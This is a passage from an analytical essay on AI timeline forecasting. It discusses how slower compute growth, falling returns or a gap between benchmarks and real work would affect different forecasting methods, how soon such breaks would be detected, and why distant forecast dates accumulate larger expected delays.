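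| Surveys and expert panels | Perhaps more accurate | Perhaps more accurate | Perhaps more accurate | Too late |
| Erdil's revenue and chip trends | Too early | Too early | Too early if revenue stalls | Too late |
| Roodman's economic history | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | Probably too late |
| Davidson, counting years | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | Probability too low |

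Slower growth in compute would make more of the methods that give early dates fail than any other change in the trends. The size of the error would depend on how compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues calculated a four-year delay in reaching a one-month time horizon. A compute-based model would give a similar answer if it also allowed algorithmic progress to slow.

If returns to compute fall, trend lines bend, but a compute-based model's failure is harder to see because its projection of effective compute can still be exactly right.

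A gap between test scores and real work would affect the methods more unevenly. Forecasts based on time horizons would suffer more than those based on coding uplift or revenue, which measure something closer to real work. Cotra's anchors did not use test scores, so this gap alone would not weaken them.

Unlike the other forecasts, surveys could become more accurate if progress slowed, because the expert panel's dates are cautious. An acceleration beyond the current trends would hurt their accuracy more, and METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that one may already have begun.

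### How soon a failure would show

If compute growth slowed, the change would appear first in chip sales, perhaps within a few quarters, but even there it would be hard to confirm. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The break would take longer to detect in time horizons, because they must be about half of what the old trend implied before the gap matches METR's usual margin of error. That would take 14 months if compute growth halved and algorithmic progress slowed with it, or more than two and a half years if algorithmic progress kept its pace. Someone forecasting AI for 2028 might not see clear evidence of the break before then.

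A company can detect falling returns to compute when it trains a much larger model that performs only slightly better. Training compute is now growing 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, so companies run this test fairly often. They may not publish a disappointing result, and gains from reinforcement learning could hide it from outsiders.

A gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance on real work would probably take the longest to establish. Benchmarks cannot measure it, and revenue can rise for reasons other than better performance. Repeated experiments on real tasks would be better evidence, as would companies trying to replace staff with AI and then hiring them back.

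Upward breaks in a trend can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster after October 2025, but METR published its assessment 13 months later, only after studying the company from inside. A forecast for 2027 made during those months could already have been out of date.

A forecast with a distant date, such as a median of 2047, cannot fail this decade unless AI arrives early, whatever happens to chips. Researchers can test it sooner only if the forecaster also predicts what should happen in the meantime.

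### Would a break falsify the forecasts?

"Falsify" is too strong a word for most of these failures. A prediction that an Automated Coder will arrive in 2029 is wrong if it doesn't. But Halstead's August 2026 forecast gave it an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035. If it hadn't arrived by then, that would be disappointing, but it wouldn't refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 20% chance.

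The evidence would still count somewhat against Halstead. Suppose a more sceptical forecaster had given only a 40% chance of arrival by the same date. The sceptic would have given a 60% chance of no arrival and Halstead 20%, so the result would favour the sceptic by three to one. If we had trusted them equally before, we would now give the sceptic's model a 75% chance of being the better one.

The AI Futures Model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach both allow for a slowdown in growth. If growth slowed about as they projected, that would support those parts of the models, even if people who had read only the medians felt misled. A slowdown would be evidence against the models if it came earlier or was larger than they allowed for.

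The AI Futures forecasts are harder to judge because they apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and it isn't always clear what counts as a technical limit. A shortage of electrical transformers seems to count. A state's ban on data centres over noise and pollution is harder to classify, as is lenders becoming too nervous to lend. On a strict reading, Anthropic's six-week postponement already breaks the condition.

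The forecasters could prevent most disputes by estimating how much delay the deliberate limits caused. If a law required a 90-day wait for each new model, and a company released two models before the forecast date, the law could explain at most about six months of delay. An Automated Coder that arrived three years late would still count against the forecast.

Anyone who plans with these forecasts also has to account for the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which the forecasts leave out. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of a particular kind of AI by the end of 2028 at full speed, a reader who sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that should lower the probability to 45%.

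The parts of a forecast are easier to test than its final date. The compute forecast published with AI 2027 projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027. That projection could prove wrong in 2027 whether or not powerful AI exists. OpenAI's fourfold growth in 2025 suggests it has held up so far.

### Why distant dates are more exposed

A forecast depends on the trend only up to the date it predicts. If, for illustration, the trend had a 10% chance each year of a lasting break, it would survive *T* years with probability 0.9^*T*, which is 0.81 for two years and 0.35 for ten.

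Survival isn't quite the right measure, because a break just before the forecast date does little harm. If growth halves after *t* years, the remaining *T* − *t* years of progress take twice as long, so the delay is *T* − *t*. Averaging over all the times at which the break might come, and counting no delay if it doesn't come before the date, gives:

average delay = *T* − (1 − 0.9^*T*) / 0.105

Here 0.105 is the continuous rate that corresponds to 10% a year.

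| Years until the forecast date | Chance that the trend survives | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.2 years |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.8 years |
| 20 | 0.12 | 11.7 years |

The ten-year date is five times as far away as the two-year date, but its average delay is about 19 times as long. Distant dates are also more exposed to upward breaks. If the break doubled growth instead of halving it, AI would arrive early by half the amounts in the last column, which is 1.9 years for the ten-year forecast.

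The chance of a break probably varies from year to year. Companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use in 2027, while limits on electricity, spending and the largest companies' share of the chip supply become more serious around 2030. If the chance of a break is 3% in each of the first two years and 15% a year afterwards, the trend has a 94% chance of lasting two years and a 26% chance of lasting ten. Deliberate limits don't follow this pattern because they become more likely as AI approaches a dangerous level, whenever that is.

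A forecast with a near date depends less on this premise, but it can easily be wrong for other reasons. A forecast of an Automated Coder in 2027 depends on present AI already being close to that level and on the recent speed-up being about as large as METR estimates.
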